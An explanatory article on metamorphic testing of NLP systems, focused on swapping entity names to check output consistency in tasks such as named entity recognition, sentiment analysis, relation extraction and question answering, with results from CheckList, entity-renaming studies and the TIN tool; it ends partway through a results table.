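# Metamorphic testing of NLP systems: consistency under entity substitution as a test oracle

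## What problem does metamorphic testing solve?

Metamorphic testing checks software by running it on several related inputs and comparing the outputs for consistency. The tester does not need to know the correct output for any of the inputs. Computer scientists introduced the method in 1998 with examples from searching, graphs and linear algebra. Since 2018, researchers have also used it in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds systems for translating text, classifying it and answering questions about it. In one common kind of test, the tester changes only a name in a sentence. If a system rates "Anna was delighted with the hotel" as positive and "Fatima was delighted with the hotel" as neutral, the tester can tell that at least one rating is wrong without labeling either sentence.

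### The oracle problem

Testing a program means running it and deciding whether the output is acceptable. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, call a procedure that makes this decision a test oracle, and they trace the term to a 1978 paper by William Howden. An oracle can be a formal specification, a file of stored answers, or a person who reads the output. Most testers in industry have no machine-checkable specification, so people have to judge the output, which is slow and expensive.

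Sometimes even a patient person cannot check whether a program's output is correct. Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2018), in *Metamorphic Testing*, give the example of a program that looks for the shortest path between two points in a large network. To confirm its answer by brute force, a tester would have to list every other path, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of points. An oracle is a way to check whether an output is correct, and the oracle problem arises when no oracle exists or when one exists but is impractical to use.

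Sentences are easy to collect in large numbers, but Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, point out that the usual oracle is a set of human-written labels, which is small and expensive. The problem has grown with large language models (LLMs), systems that train on very large amounts of text and then carry out many different tasks from written instructions. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, argues that LLM failures can be rare and can depend on small details of phrasing, so confidence may take millions of test inputs. That number is a rough guess in a magazine column, not a measurement. Terragni also makes what seems a stronger argument, that a team using a ready-made model never has to assemble labelled training data and so usually has none left over for testing.

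Even a team that can afford annotators may not get reference answers it can test against. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) observe in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* that summarization, dialogue and many kinds of question allow several acceptable outputs. A single stored answer would therefore reject good outputs along with bad ones.

### Relations between outputs

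The textbook example of a way around the problem uses the sine function. Suppose a program returns −0.5365 for the sine of 12 (in radians). Most people could not tell whether that is right without a second program they trust. But sin(π − x) = sin x for every x. In *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing*, Segura, Fraser and colleagues (2016) therefore suggest running the program again on π − 12, which is about −8.858, and comparing the two results. If they differ by more than a rounding error, at least one is wrong.

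The input can also be a sentence instead of a number. Given "Maria Keller moved to Lyon in 2015", a system that finds names and labels what they refer to should label "Maria Keller" as a person and "Lyon" as a place. If "Amina Yusuf" replaces "Maria Keller", the system should label the new name as a person and still label "Lyon" as a place. If it misses the new name or labels "Lyon" as a person, the two outputs are inconsistent.

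The rule that connects the outputs is a metamorphic relation. Cho and colleagues write it as an implication:

Rᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)), with n ≥ 2

Here f is the system under test, x₁ to xₙ are the inputs, Rᵢ is a relation between the inputs and Rₒ is a relation between the outputs. Whenever Rᵢ holds, Rₒ must hold. For the sine program, Rᵢ is x₂ = π − x₁ and Rₒ is f(x₁) = f(x₂). For the sentence about Lyon, Rᵢ is "x₂ is x₁ with one person's name in place of another's", and Rₒ is "f(x₂) is f(x₁) with the same replacement". A violation is a case where Rᵢ holds and Rₒ doesn't. If Rᵢ doesn't hold, because the replacement mistakenly produced a different sort of sentence, we can't conclude anything about the system from the test.

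The output relation does not have to be an equality. In a search engine example from Segura and colleagues, adding a keyword to a query should never increase the number of results. Their search for "metamorphic" returned about 4.2 million results and "metamorphic testing" returned 8,380, so the relation held. They also distinguish metamorphic relations, which connect different runs of a program, from assertions in code, which must hold within each run.

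Chen and colleagues' 2018 review defines a metamorphic relation as a necessary property of the target algorithm, meaning one that follows logically from it. The sine identity qualifies because it is a theorem, but no theorem guarantees that the right answer to a question about a text stays the same when a name changes, and names do carry information about people and places. Relations can also have a weaker basis. *Metamorphic Relations for Enhancing System Understanding and Use*, by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, describes earlier work in which users derived relations from what they expected of a system, without knowing its design. Tests that replace names rest on similar expectations, so whoever builds one has to argue that the expectation is reasonable for the text and the task.

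### How a test runs

The tester starts with a source input, which can come from an existing dataset, records of real use or a random generator. A transformation, usually a short program, turns the source input into one or more follow-up inputs that satisfy the input relation. For the sentence about Lyon, it would replace the person's name with another. The source input and its follow-up inputs form a metamorphic group. The tester runs the system on every member of the group and checks the outputs against the output relation, without judging whether any particular output is correct. The failure rate is the number of violations divided by the number of groups run.

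Each step needs more care with text than with numbers. For 15 of the 36 relations they tested, Cho and colleagues could write the transformation as ordinary code, such as a function that adds typos. For the other 21, which include paraphrasing, they had an LLM rewrite the text. They did not formally validate these rewrites beyond preliminary checks, but discarded groups that failed a relation's additional requirements.

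With an LLM, testers also have to decide what counts as the input, because the model receives a text together with an instruction, such as "decide whether this review is positive". Cho and colleagues transform only the text, because changing the instruction could itself alter the output. The same model can also answer the same prompt differently on two occasions, and Zheng and colleagues note that this may happen even with settings meant to remove randomness. Before attributing a changed answer to a changed name, a tester should therefore know how often the answer changes when the name stays the same. Cho and colleagues report that this kind of instability was not a major concern in their experiments.

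Outputs are easy to compare when the system chooses from a short list of labels, since two labels either match or don't. Free text is harder to compare because different strings, such as "in 2015" and "the year 2015", can have the same meaning. Cho and colleagues therefore used a small language model to score the similarity of free-text answers, and treated a score above 0.8 as "the same". For relations that require the outputs to differ, they set the threshold at 0.4. They chose both thresholds by hand from preliminary results, keeping the values that retained 75% of the genuine failures. Terragni concedes that the similarity score effectively becomes part of the oracle, so errors in the score become errors in the test.

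Metamorphic testing lets a tester run many tests, because a relation only has to be devised once and then applies to any number of suitable texts. Cho and colleagues drew 1,000 examples from each of four datasets and ran about 560,000 metamorphic groups on three LLMs. The datasets had labels, but the researchers used them only to compare metamorphic testing with ordinary scoring.

### From sorted lists to names

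Metamorphic testing began partly as an answer to the oracle problem and partly as a way to make use of tests that a program passes. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) observed that testers lose interest in a test once the program passes it, and argued that a passed test is still useful because it shows where to look next. One of their examples is a program that searches the sorted list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40 by repeatedly halving it. The program correctly finds 25 at position 6, but it has a bug that makes it skip one entry too many whenever it continues in the upper half. They suggest searching next for the neighbours of the number just found, 18 and 40, and the faulty program reports both as missing.

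In that example the tester knows the right answers to the new searches. Chen, Cheung and Yiu's method takes its modern form with the shortest-path program, for which they did not have the right answers. The distance from a to b in a two-way network must equal the distance from b to a. The tester can also pick any point on the path the program returned and ask for the distances from there to each end, which must add up to the original distance. The follow-up inputs in this second check depend on an earlier output. The formula above leaves such cases out, though Cho and colleagues found that it covers almost all the relations in the NLP literature.

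The example closest to name replacement involves systems of linear equations. If a tester swaps two equations, the solution must not change. If the tester swaps two columns of coefficients, which amounts to exchanging two unknowns, the two corresponding entries of the solution must swap and the rest must stay the same. Name replacement works in much the same way. Replacing a name in a review should not change the verdict on whether the review is positive, but it should change that one name in a list of the people in the text.

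Segura and colleagues cite work from before 1998 that checked numerical programs with mathematical identities, and they credit the 1998 report with extending the idea to relations of any kind. They counted 119 papers on metamorphic testing up to November 2015, across more than twelve application areas. The method's best-known success is in testing compilers. According to Chen and colleagues, one very simple relation exposed over 100 faults in two popular C compilers, GCC and LLVM.

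Metamorphic testing came late to NLP. Cho and colleagues searched Google Scholar for papers from January 1998 to June 2024 that mentioned metamorphic testing together with NLP or language models. Of the 1,024 papers they reviewed, 44 tested a language system and spelled out their relations, and none of those 44 dates from before 2018. Because the search looked for the word "metamorphic", it could easily have missed papers that used the same idea under another name. It also excluded papers that tested only for bias or fairness, and changing a name to suggest a different gender or ethnicity is an obvious way to test for bias. The twenty-year gap is therefore better evidence of when the software-testing tradition reached NLP than of when anyone first tested a system by swapping names.

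Metamorphic testing of machine translation has used name replacement almost from the start. According to Cao, Li and colleagues (2020), in *SemMT*, the first metamorphic study of machine translation was Pesu, Zhen and colleagues (2018), *A Monte Carlo Method for Metamorphic Testing of Machine Translation Services*, which assessed Google Translate, Microsoft Translator and Youdao Translate by comparing translations into different languages. In the same year, Sun and Zhou (2018), in *Metamorphic testing for machine translations*, tested English-to-Chinese translation by Google and Microsoft without human reference translations. Cao and colleagues report that Sun and Zhou took short subject-verb-object sentences and replaced the human name before "likes" or "hates" and the brand name after it. One pair was "Mike loves to eat KFC" and "Mouse loves to eat KFC". A translator might fairly treat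 "Mouse" as a nickname or an animal, but the translation of "loves to eat KFC" should be the same in both sentences.

The literature has grown quickly since then, especially after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Zheng and colleagues now count 93 studies that combine metamorphic testing with LLMs. Cho and colleagues found 191 different relations for 24 tasks in the 44 papers they reviewed. Only some involve names, and many others add typos, shuffle sentences or swap words for synonyms.

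### Tasks and scores

Five tasks come up repeatedly in research on changed names.

- Named entity recognition (NER) means finding the names in a text and sorting them by type, as in the example of Maria Keller and Lyon. An entity is the particular person, place, organisation, drug or other thing that a name refers to.
- In sentiment analysis, the system judges how positive or negative a text is. The output is often a single label: positive, negative or neutral.
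- Relation extraction starts from a text and two entities in it, and the system has to identify the connection between them, for instance that one person is the employer of the other. The word "relation" here has nothing to do with metamorphic relations.
- For reading comprehension, the system receives a passage and a question and has to answer from the passage. Cho and colleagues list this task as question answering with context.
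- Closed-book question answering leaves out the passage. The system can draw only on what it retained from training, so a question about a different person will usually have a different answer.

Researchers normally score these tasks against labels. Accuracy is the share of inputs whose output matches the label, so a system that classifies 940 of 1,000 reviews correctly has an accuracy of 94%. Accuracy suits sentiment analysis but can mislead badly in NER, because most words in a text are not names. In a 300-word article where ten names take up 15 words, a recogniser that marks nothing is still correct on 285 words, or 95%.

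NER researchers therefore prefer F1, which combines two other numbers. Precision is the share of the names marked by the system that are correct, and recall is the share of the names in the text that the system found. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the recogniser marks eight names in that article and gets the boundaries and type right for six of them. Its precision is 6/8 = 0.75, its recall is 6/10 = 0.6, and its F1 is about 0.67. The recogniser that marks nothing has a recall and an F1 of zero. In reading comprehension, researchers often compute F1 over the words that an answer shares with the label. If the label is "Lyon" and the system answers "in Lyon", precision is 0.5, recall is 1, and F1 is again about 0.67.

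## When should a prediction stay the same after a name is changed?

Replacing a name changes the correct answer for some tasks but not others, so before running a test, the tester has to decide what kind of name to substitute and what output to expect.

### Which name to put in

The mildest change, alias substitution, replaces an entity's name with another name for the same entity. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) took aliases from Wikidata, a public database of facts about entities, and put them into passages that a question-answering system had to read. In a passage about the gates of heaven, "Saint Peter" became "Simon Peter". Both names refer to the same person, so if the system now names somebody else, it has reacted to the wording. The tester assumes that the two names are interchangeable in that text. Longpre and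 colleagues tested T5, a text-generating language model, on questions it had answered correctly before the change. At least 15% of the new answers matched neither name, but when they read 40 of these answers, they found that 40% were the original answer in different words.

Same-type substitution replaces the entity itself with another of the same kind. Longpre and colleagues drew some of the new names from the answers to other questions in the dataset, so an altered passage could say that the fashion designer Mary Quant guards the gates of heaven. They drew others from Wikidata according to how often people view the entity's Wikipedia page. The tester assumes that the text determines the answer for the new entity just as it did for the old one. If that's right, a failure suggests that the system was relying on an association with one of the two names.

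Another possible explanation is that the new name is unfamiliar. Yan, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Reading Comprehension Models to Entity Renaming*, separated these explanations by taking new names from different sources. Some were answers from elsewhere in the same test set, so they added no new names to the test. If accuracy drops with these, unfamiliar names are unlikely to be the main reason. Others came from databases of American first names and surnames and of the world's countries, states and cities, which include many rarer names. Siro and Ajayi (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models*, went further by replacing the names of people, organisations, places and nationalities in a well-known reading comprehension dataset with African names.

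Yan and colleagues also replaced names with random strings of the same length and capitalisation, so a five-letter name might become "Uqlcs". They treat such a string as an extreme case of a name from a language that the model rarely saw in training. A random string has no associations, and the tester has to assume that the context alone determines the answer. The test is harsh, and a failure is hard to interpret because the model may have trouble with the spelling or may not recognise the string as a name. Real names from such a language, as in Siro and Ajayi's test, give more direct evidence of how the model handles them.

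The tester can also avoid new names by reshuffling the ones already in the text. In *Automated Testing and Improvement of Named Entity Recognition Systems*, Yu, Hu and colleagues (2023) start from a sentence that mentions three companies, "Spotify, Apple Music, and Deezer", and three singers, Ed Sheeran, Drake and Taylor Swift. They shuffle the companies among themselves and the singers among themselves, and expect the recogniser to find the same companies and singers as before. Every name was already in the original sentence, so a failure suggests that the recogniser's prediction depends on the order of the names or the words next to them.

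Longpre and colleagues also tried replacing an entity with one of a different type. For example, one replacement put the United Nations in charge of the gates of heaven. Human raters found only 16% of these replacements grammatical. The researchers wanted to see how models handle nonsense. A model that declines to give the nonsensical answer may well be right, so this kind of replacement isn't useful for a consistency test.

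### What output to expect

Write σ for the substitution, so that σ(x) is the text x with the new name in place of the old one, and f for the system under test. The simplest expectation is invariance, which means that the output must not change at all:

f(σ(x)) = f(x)

This suits sentiment analysis but not entity recognition, where the new name has to appear in the output. There the tester expects equivariance, meaning that the output changes by exactly the substitution made in the input:

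f(σ(x)) = σ(f(x))

On the right-hand side, σ replaces the name in the old output. If the old output doesn't contain the name, σ leaves it unchanged, and equivariance amounts to invariance. This is convenient for reading comprehension, where only some answers contain the changed name.

The tester may also know that the output should change in some other way. If g is a rule for turning the old output into the new one, the expectation is

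f(σ(x)) = g(f(x))

Suppose a relation extractor receives a sentence and the pair (Maria Lopez, Siemens), and answers "employee of". If the tester reverses the pair but keeps the sentence the same, the answer should become "employer of". Here g is a table that maps each relation to its inverse. Invariance is the special case in which g does nothing, and equivariance is the one in which g makes the same substitution as σ.

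Machine translation needs more care because the name may look different in the other language and the words around it may have to change. "Maria was delighted" is "Maria était ravie" in French, but "Paul was delighted" is "Paul était ravi". A test that requires everything except the name to stay identical will report a correct translation as an error. Xie, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Word Closure-Based Metamorphic Testing for Machine Translation*, describe an earlier method that replaces one word, roughly removes its translation from both outputs and measures how similar the remainders are. Their own method links each group of input words to its translation in both outputs and compares meanings group by group. They also describe a test that replaces a word with one that has a different meaning and expects the translation to change.

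### Invariance tests in CheckList

CheckList introduced these expectations to many NLP researchers who had not worked on software testing. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presents it as a method and software tool for testing one ability of a model at a time, such as handling negation or names. CheckList has three types of test. A minimum functionality test is a set of simple labeled examples. The other two types, which the paper traces to metamorphic testing, need no labels. An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the prediction, and a directional expectation test makes a change that should shift the prediction in a known way.

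To test sentiment analysis, Ribeiro and colleagues changed place names and people's names in unlabelled tweets to airlines. In one tweet, a customer wanted the airline to be the first to fly to Cuba, and they replaced "Cuba" with "Canada". They counted a failure only if the predicted label changed and its probability moved by more than 0.1, so tiny shifts near a boundary between labels did not count. They tested three commercial services in November 2019. Changing the place name caused failures in 20.8% of cases for Google, 14.8% for Amazon and 7.0% for Microsoft. Changing a person's name caused failures in 15.1%, 9.1% and 2.4% of cases, respectively.

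Another of their tasks, deciding whether two questions are duplicates, shows that the correct output can depend on where a name is replaced. If Nicole Perez replaces Hillary Clinton in both "Why isn't Hillary Clinton in jail?" and "Is Hillary Clinton going to go to jail?", the verdict should stay the same. If the name changes in only one question, the questions are about different people and the verdict must be "not duplicates", whatever it was before. Ribeiro and colleagues ran both tests on BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, and its successor RoBERTa, after training them for this task. BERT failed in 11.8% of cases when the name changed in both questions and 35.1% when it changed in only one. RoBERTa failed in 9.4% and 30.1%, respectively.

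The two tests work best together, because high consistency after a name change is a good sign only if the model also responds to names when it should. A model that ignored names would pass the first test perfectly but fail the second whenever it had classified the original questions as duplicates.

### One sentence, five tasks

The table shows what a tester can expect after three kinds of replacement in the sentence "Maria Lopez joined Siemens in Munich". For reading comprehension, the question is "Which company did Maria Lopez join?", and for closed-book question answering it is "In which city was Siemens founded?"

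| Task | Alias: "Siemens AG" for "Siemens" | Same type: "Bosch" for "Siemens" | Random string for "Siemens" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named entity recognition | Equivariance | Equivariance | Equivariance, if the context shows that it is an organisation |
| Sentiment analysis | Invariance | Invariance | Invariance |
| Relation extraction | Invariance | Invariance | Invariance, if the context shows that it is a company |
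| Reading comprehension | Either name is correct | Equivariance | Equivariance |
| Closed-book question answering | Invariance | No relation | No relation |

Entity recognition is usually the safest task for name substitution when the replacements are ordinary names. Random strings are riskier because the context often doesn't determine the entity type. If "Maria Lopez joined Siemens in Munich" becomes "Maria Lopez joined Siemens in Qarvel", "Qarvel" could be a town or a month, so a recogniser that no longer labels it as a place has not clearly made a mistake.

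The sentence about Maria Lopez has neutral sentiment whichever company she joined, but other sentences use names to praise or blame. "This car is built like a Rolls-Royce" is a compliment, and it stops being one if the tester replaces Rolls-Royce with a make known for breaking down. Both are makes of car, so checking that the entity types match will not catch the problem.

Given the sentence "Maria Lopez joined Siemens", a relation extractor should predict that she is an employee of the company, and it should predict the same relation if Siemens is replaced with Bosch. If Siemens is replaced with the Green Party, "joined" most likely means that she became a member, so the correct prediction changes even though the sentence is still grammatical and still about an organisation.

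In reading comprehension, whether the answer should change depends on which name is replaced. If "Bosch" replaces "Siemens" in the passage, the answer must change from "Siemens" to "Bosch". If "Amina Yusuf" replaces "Maria Lopez" in both passage and question, the answer must remain "Siemens". When the new name is an alias of the old one, Longpre and colleagues accept either name. Some questions about the same passage don't permit any metamorphic relation. Answering "Germany" to "In which country did Maria Lopez start work?" requires knowing that Munich is in Germany. If "Lyon" replaces "Munich", the right answer becomes "France", which the tester can't get from the old answer by any substitution.

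The correct answer to a closed-book question nearly always depends on the name. Siemens was founded in Berlin and Bosch in Stuttgart, so a system asked where each company was founded should give different answers. The tester would have to look up the new answer to check it, which makes this an ordinary labelled test. Substituting an alias still works, because Siemens AG is the same company as Siemens. With an invented company, the tester can check whether the system responds that the answer is unknown, but this checks a single output rather than a relation between two.

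The table omits reshuffling because its example sentence has only one name of each type. In "Maria Lopez replaced Jonas Weber at Siemens", a tester could swap the two people's names. A recogniser should still find two people and a company, but the answer to "Who left?" should change from Jonas Weber to Maria Lopez. This is another case of equivariance, where σ swaps the two names.

### Conditions for a valid replacement

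A table like this is reliable only if the replacements were made correctly, and programs that replace names in thousands of texts make mistakes. The new entity needs to match the old one more closely than broad types such as "person" or "number" guarantee. Longpre and colleagues sorted answers into five types (people, dates, numbers, organisations and locations), and their substitutions produced the sentence "There are 1000 sq metres farmers" in a passage about American agriculture. They suggest finer types as an improvement. Yan and colleagues used finer types, dividing places into countries, states and cities, and first names into male, female and neutral. They count a name as male if it is more than twice as common among men as among women.

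The program also has to replace every mention of the entity and nothing else. If it changes only the full name, a later sentence saying that "Lopez" moved to a new flat will refer to someone the passage never introduced. A question about the entity needs the new name too, because the old one no longer appears in the passage, so Yan and colleagues replace the name in the passage, the question and the stored answer. String matching can also replace too much. In one of Longpre and colleagues' examples, the original answer is the country Jordan, and the altered passage begins "The His Airness River is a 251-kilometre long river". The program had apparently mistaken the country for the basketball player Michael Jordan, whose nicknames include His Airness, and it had also renamed the river.

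Grammar matters because a broken sentence, rather than the new name, may change the prediction. *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (2024) cites earlier work in which entity substitution damaged the passage's grammar, which can itself lower performance. In English, the errors are usually in pronouns, articles and number. Keeping a name's gender mainly keeps the pronouns correct, so it is unnecessary in a text without them. Some tests change gender on purpose. Ribeiro and colleagues gave a BERT model texts such as "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked who the doctor was. The model wrongly chose the man 89.1% of the time, but when the roles were swapped, it was wrong only 3.2% of the time.

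The new name must also be consistent with the rest of the text. "Maria Lopez joined Siemens in Lyon, the capital of Bavaria" is a poor test because it gives the system two incompatible statements. If the new name contradicts only facts outside the text, the correct answer depends on the task. Longpre and colleagues changed a passage so that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917, then asked whom the United States fought in the First World War. "Taiwan" is correct if the task is to answer from the passage, but "Germany" is better if the user wants a true answer. The relation is valid only if the system's instructions make clear which kind of answer to give, and a vague prompt to a general-purpose LLM may not.

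Finally, the correct answer must not depend on facts about the entity that the text leaves out. This condition rules out most closed-book questions, and it can also fail unnoticed in reading comprehension. SearchQA and TriviaQA, two of the datasets Yan and colleagues used, pair questions with web passages that contain the answer string, but nobody checked that the passages support the answer. When Yan and colleagues substituted names from databases, BERT's score fell by 19 and 23 percentage points on these datasets, compared with 2 to 5 points on three datasets where people had marked the answer in the passage. They suspect that training on passages without enough evidence teaches a model to rely on names. That seems plausible, but the test passages have the same defect. Without evidence in the passage, a reader who answered the original question from background knowledge can't answer the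 renamed one, so some of the drop may not be due to errors by the model.

People can check a sample of the altered texts to see how often these conditions hold. Longpre and colleagues had annotators judge 80 to 100 examples for each kind of replacement. They rated a replacement fluent if it was grammatical in context, and correct if they picked out the expected answer themselves when reading the altered passage.

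| Text | Fluent | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 91% |
| Alias | 86% | 80% |
| Same type, from the same dataset | 84% | 82% |
| Same type, chosen by popularity | 98% | 87% |

The annotators missed the expected answer 9% of the time even with the original text, so the replacements account for a further 4 to 11 percentage points. Alias substitution is the safest kind in theory, but these results show that it is not especially safe when a program carries it out. The samples are too small to rank aliases against same-type names. Faulty substitutions are one source of false alarms. Yan and colleagues checked 30 examples for each type of entity and found that their program had substituted correctly in 86.7% of cases for people and 96.7% for organisations and places.

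### Relations that researchers have proposed

The 191 relations that Cho and colleagues collected from the literature give an idea of how far researchers have taken name replacement. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, in *Metamorphic Relations Catalog For Testing NLP Systems*, publish them as an online list that other people can add to. It has 32 relations for sentiment analysis, 25 for question answering without a passage, 17 for entity recognition, 14 for question answering with a passage and 8 for relation extraction. These numbers say little about how much attention a task has received, since 20 of the 32 sentiment relations come from a single paper. The main relations that involve entities are these:

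| Task | Change to the input | Expected output |
|---|---|---|
| Several tasks | Replace names or pronouns with others of the same category | Same |
| Closed-book question answering | Replace a name with an alias | Same |
| Translation | Replace a word with another of the same category | Same except for the substitute |
| Entity recognition | Replace a company with one of its sub-companies | Recognised as a sub-company |
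| Relation extraction | Replace an entity with another of the same category | Same |
| Relation extraction | Replace an entity with a broader one, such as a city with a country | Same or broader relation |
| Relation extraction | Replace an entity with another expression for it in the text, such as "she" | Same |
| Relation extraction | Replace an entity with a related one of another type, such as "52" with "52-year-old" | Same |
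| Relation extraction | Exchange the two entities of a symmetric relation, such as "sibling of" | Same |
| Relation extraction | Exchange the two entities of an asymmetric relation, such as "parent of" | Opposite relation |

Most of the entries are forms of invariance, and "same except for the substitute" is equivariance. Relation extraction has the most variety, probably because its outputs have a logical structure that a tester can use.

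When Cho and colleagues tried the last two rows on three LLMs, exchanging the entities of a symmetric relation produced violations in 6% of groups, while exchanging those of an asymmetric relation produced them in 80%. An extractor that ignored the order of the entities would show this pattern in an extreme form, with no violations in the symmetric test and violations in every group in the asymmetric one. Comparing outputs often goes wrong in relation extraction because two entities can have several relations at once, but Cho and colleagues single out the asymmetric exchange as a test with few false alarms.

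The catalogue describes each relation briefly, and a tester still has to turn that description into a program. Cho and colleagues argue that a relation for language is closer to a guideline than to a rule such as x² = (−x)², where the description is also the implementation. For example, "Replace names with others of the same category" could allow swapping any person's name for any other, or only a woman's surname for another woman's surname from the same country. The first version will break more texts than the second.

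### Relations between several texts

Most relations for NLP start from one source input. Manino, Rozanova and colleagues (2022), in *Systematicity, Compositionality and Transitivity of Deep NLP Models*, proposed relations that start from two or three. Their first kind compares a pair of texts before and after the same change. Let s(x) be the positive sentiment score of a review x, and let T add a fixed sentence to it. For any two reviews x₁ and x₂, they require that

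s(x₁) < s(x₂) ⇒ s(T(x₁)) < s(T(x₂))

Adding the same neutral sentence to two reviews shouldn't change which one is more positive, and the tester can check this without knowing whether the sentence raises or lowers the scores. Manino and colleagues formed more than 112 million pairs from 10,605 film reviews and added neutral text such as "I watched this movie with my brother". A RoBERTa sentiment model changed which review it scored as more positive in 4.5% to 10% of pairs, depending on the addition.

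The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of reviews, which Manino and colleagues count as an advantage. This gives more comparisons without more reviews, but the 112 million pairs still come from 10,605 reviews, so they amount to far fewer than 112 million independent pieces of evidence. One badly scored review can appear in thousands of violations. The model took "This isn't a 'Friday' worth waiting for" for praise, and 26.9% of the pairs containing that review were violations. Other misclassified reviews appeared in no violations, so the test was finding something other than wrong labels.

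A tester could use the same design for names by putting one new hotel name into two reviews and checking that the better review still scores higher. The test would still pass if the name raised both scores slightly, which is useful where exact invariance is too strict a requirement. But it would miss a model that lowers the score of every review of a particular hotel by the same amount.

Manino and colleagues' second kind of relation checks whether an order found in a model's internal representations also appears in its output. Users of commercial services can't run this check because they don't have access to those representations. The third kind uses three inputs to test transitivity. If a model predicts that word A is a synonym of B and B is a synonym of C, it should predict that A is a synonym of C. A model trained on this task broke the relation in 80.9% of the English cases. Some of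 these violations may be harmless, because a word with two meanings can link unrelated words. For example, "bank" can be a synonym of both "shore" and "lender". Aliases fit this test better. If names A and B refer to the same company, and so do B and C, then A and C do too, as long as each name has only one meaning.

The catalogue contains two metamorphic relations of this kind for relation extraction, and both need more conditions than their short descriptions give. In one, if entity A has an asymmetric relation to B and a symmetric relation to C, then C should have the same asymmetric relation to B. This works if the symmetric relation is "is another name for". If Siemens employs Maria Lopez and Siemens AG is another name for Siemens, then Siemens AG employs her. But "sibling of" is also symmetric. If Maria Lopez works for Siemens and Jonas is her brother, it does not follow that Jonas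 works there, and an extractor that reports no connection between Jonas and Siemens is right.

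## How is a named entity recogniser tested this way?

A tester can check a named entity recogniser by changing either a name or the words around it while keeping the other fixed. TIN, a program that Yu and colleagues published in 2023, changes the surrounding words to find errors and the name to correct them. It needs only the recogniser's outputs, so it also works on commercial services whose models are not public.

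Yu and colleagues ran TIN on four recognisers. Two come from Flair, an open-source NLP library, and the other two are commercial services from Microsoft (Azure) and Amazon (AWS). Each uses a different set of categories. One Flair model was trained on CoNLL03, a widely used dataset of news stories, and has four categories: people, organisations, locations and miscellaneous names. The other was trained on the OntoNotes dataset and has 18, including dates, laws and works of art. Azure's service has 14 categories and Amazon's has nine. Only people, organisations and locations appear in all four sets, so labels written for one recogniser would be partly wrong for the others. TIN avoids this problem by comparing each recogniser's output only with other output from the same recogniser.

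### Changing the words around a name

TIN first runs the recogniser on an ordinary sentence to find out which words the recogniser labels as names. It then produces variants of the sentence.

TIN creates some variants by replacing a single word that isn't part of a name. It hides the word and uses BERT, which was trained to predict hidden words, to produce a ranked list of candidates. To keep the sentence grammatical, TIN replaces only verbs and adjectives, and only with words of the same part of speech.

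TIN creates other variants by replacing a noun phrase with one of similar meaning, such as "emergency care" with "medical care". It uses a parser to break the sentence into nested phrases, then picks a noun phrase that contains no other noun phrase.

TIN also turns statements into questions. If the main verb is a form of "to be", it moves to the front, so "Twitter was the obvious solution" becomes "Was Twitter the obvious solution?" If the sentence has an auxiliary verb, the auxiliary moves instead, so "He has faced floods" becomes "Has he faced floods?" Otherwise TIN inserts an auxiliary, as in "Do I eat a burger?" The paper's version of the Twitter question also puts the name in lowercase. If the program does this too, the test changes capitalisation as well as word order, and a recogniser that misses "twitter" may be reacting to the capitalisation.

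Finally, TIN shuffles names of the same type within a sentence, as in the earlier example with Spotify and Ed Sheeran.

All of these steps depend on the recogniser under test, because TIN uses its predictions to identify names and group them by type. If the recogniser labels "Deezer" as a person, the shuffle may put Deezer among the singers. Yu and colleagues argue that this cannot cause a false alarm, because the recogniser has already made an error in the original sentence. That is true by their definition, but a developer reading the report will find a garbled sentence, when the error that matters is in the original.

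### Filtering out bad variants

The correct label for a name can change with its context. In "The minister visited Lyon", Lyon is a city, but if "beat" replaces "visited", it is probably a football club. TIN therefore discards replacements that change the meaning too much. BERT represents each word in a sentence as a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words. If h is the vector of the old word and h′ that of the new one, TIN computes their cosine similarity:

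cos(h, h′) = (h · h′) / (‖h‖ ‖h′‖)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For a phrase, TIN averages the vectors of its words. It keeps a replacement only if the similarity is at least 0.65.

Another filter removes clumsy sentences and applies to every kind of variant. It scores how natural a sentence is by how well a language model predicts its words. TIN discards a variant if it scores below the original by more than a set limit. For the Flair model with four categories, the limit was 0.02 for questions and 0.01 for other variants. For the other three recognisers it was zero, so a variant was kept only if it scored at least as high as the original.

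Yu and colleagues chose the similarity threshold from experience. They set the naturalness limit by trying values between 0 and 0.05 and looking for a good balance between the number of tests and their quality. Someone testing a different recogniser, or the same one on medical records, would have to choose both values again and might not get equally clean tests.

### What counts as a violation

Write s for the original sentence and s′ for the variant. N(s) is the list of names that the recogniser finds in s, with their labels, and N(s, e) is the label it gives to the name e. After replacing a word or phrase, TIN requires that

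N(s, e) = N(s′, e) for every name e that occurs in both s and s′

In one of the paper's examples, a news sentence describes accounts that posed as "independent" media outlets and passed off content from BBC News Russian as their own. TIN replaced "independent" with "American". The recogniser labelled "US", which also occurs in the sentence, as a location both times. Its label for "BBC News Russian" changed from organisation to miscellaneous name, which is a violation. It also labelled "American", but TIN ignores that label because the original sentence has no label for the word to compare it with. TIN would therefore miss an error in the new word's label.

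Questions and shuffled sentences contain the same names as the original, so TIN compares the whole output:

N(s) = N(s′)

The comparison has to ignore the order of the names, because shuffling changes that order. Both relations are forms of invariance, which is simpler to check than the equivariance that replacing a name would require. But TIN's tests are limited to the names in the source texts. If a recogniser handles Yoruba names badly, TIN can detect this only with articles that mention people with Yoruba names.

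### What the tests found

Yu and colleagues collected 3,223 unlabelled sentences from BBC News and ran TIN on all four recognisers. They inspected up to 50 reports for each combination of recogniser and method, 784 in total, and confirmed 702 of them (89.5%).

| Recogniser | Word replaced | Phrase replaced | Question | Names shuffled | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flair (CoNLL03) | 43/50 | 45/50 | 33/36 | 40/50 | 86.6% |
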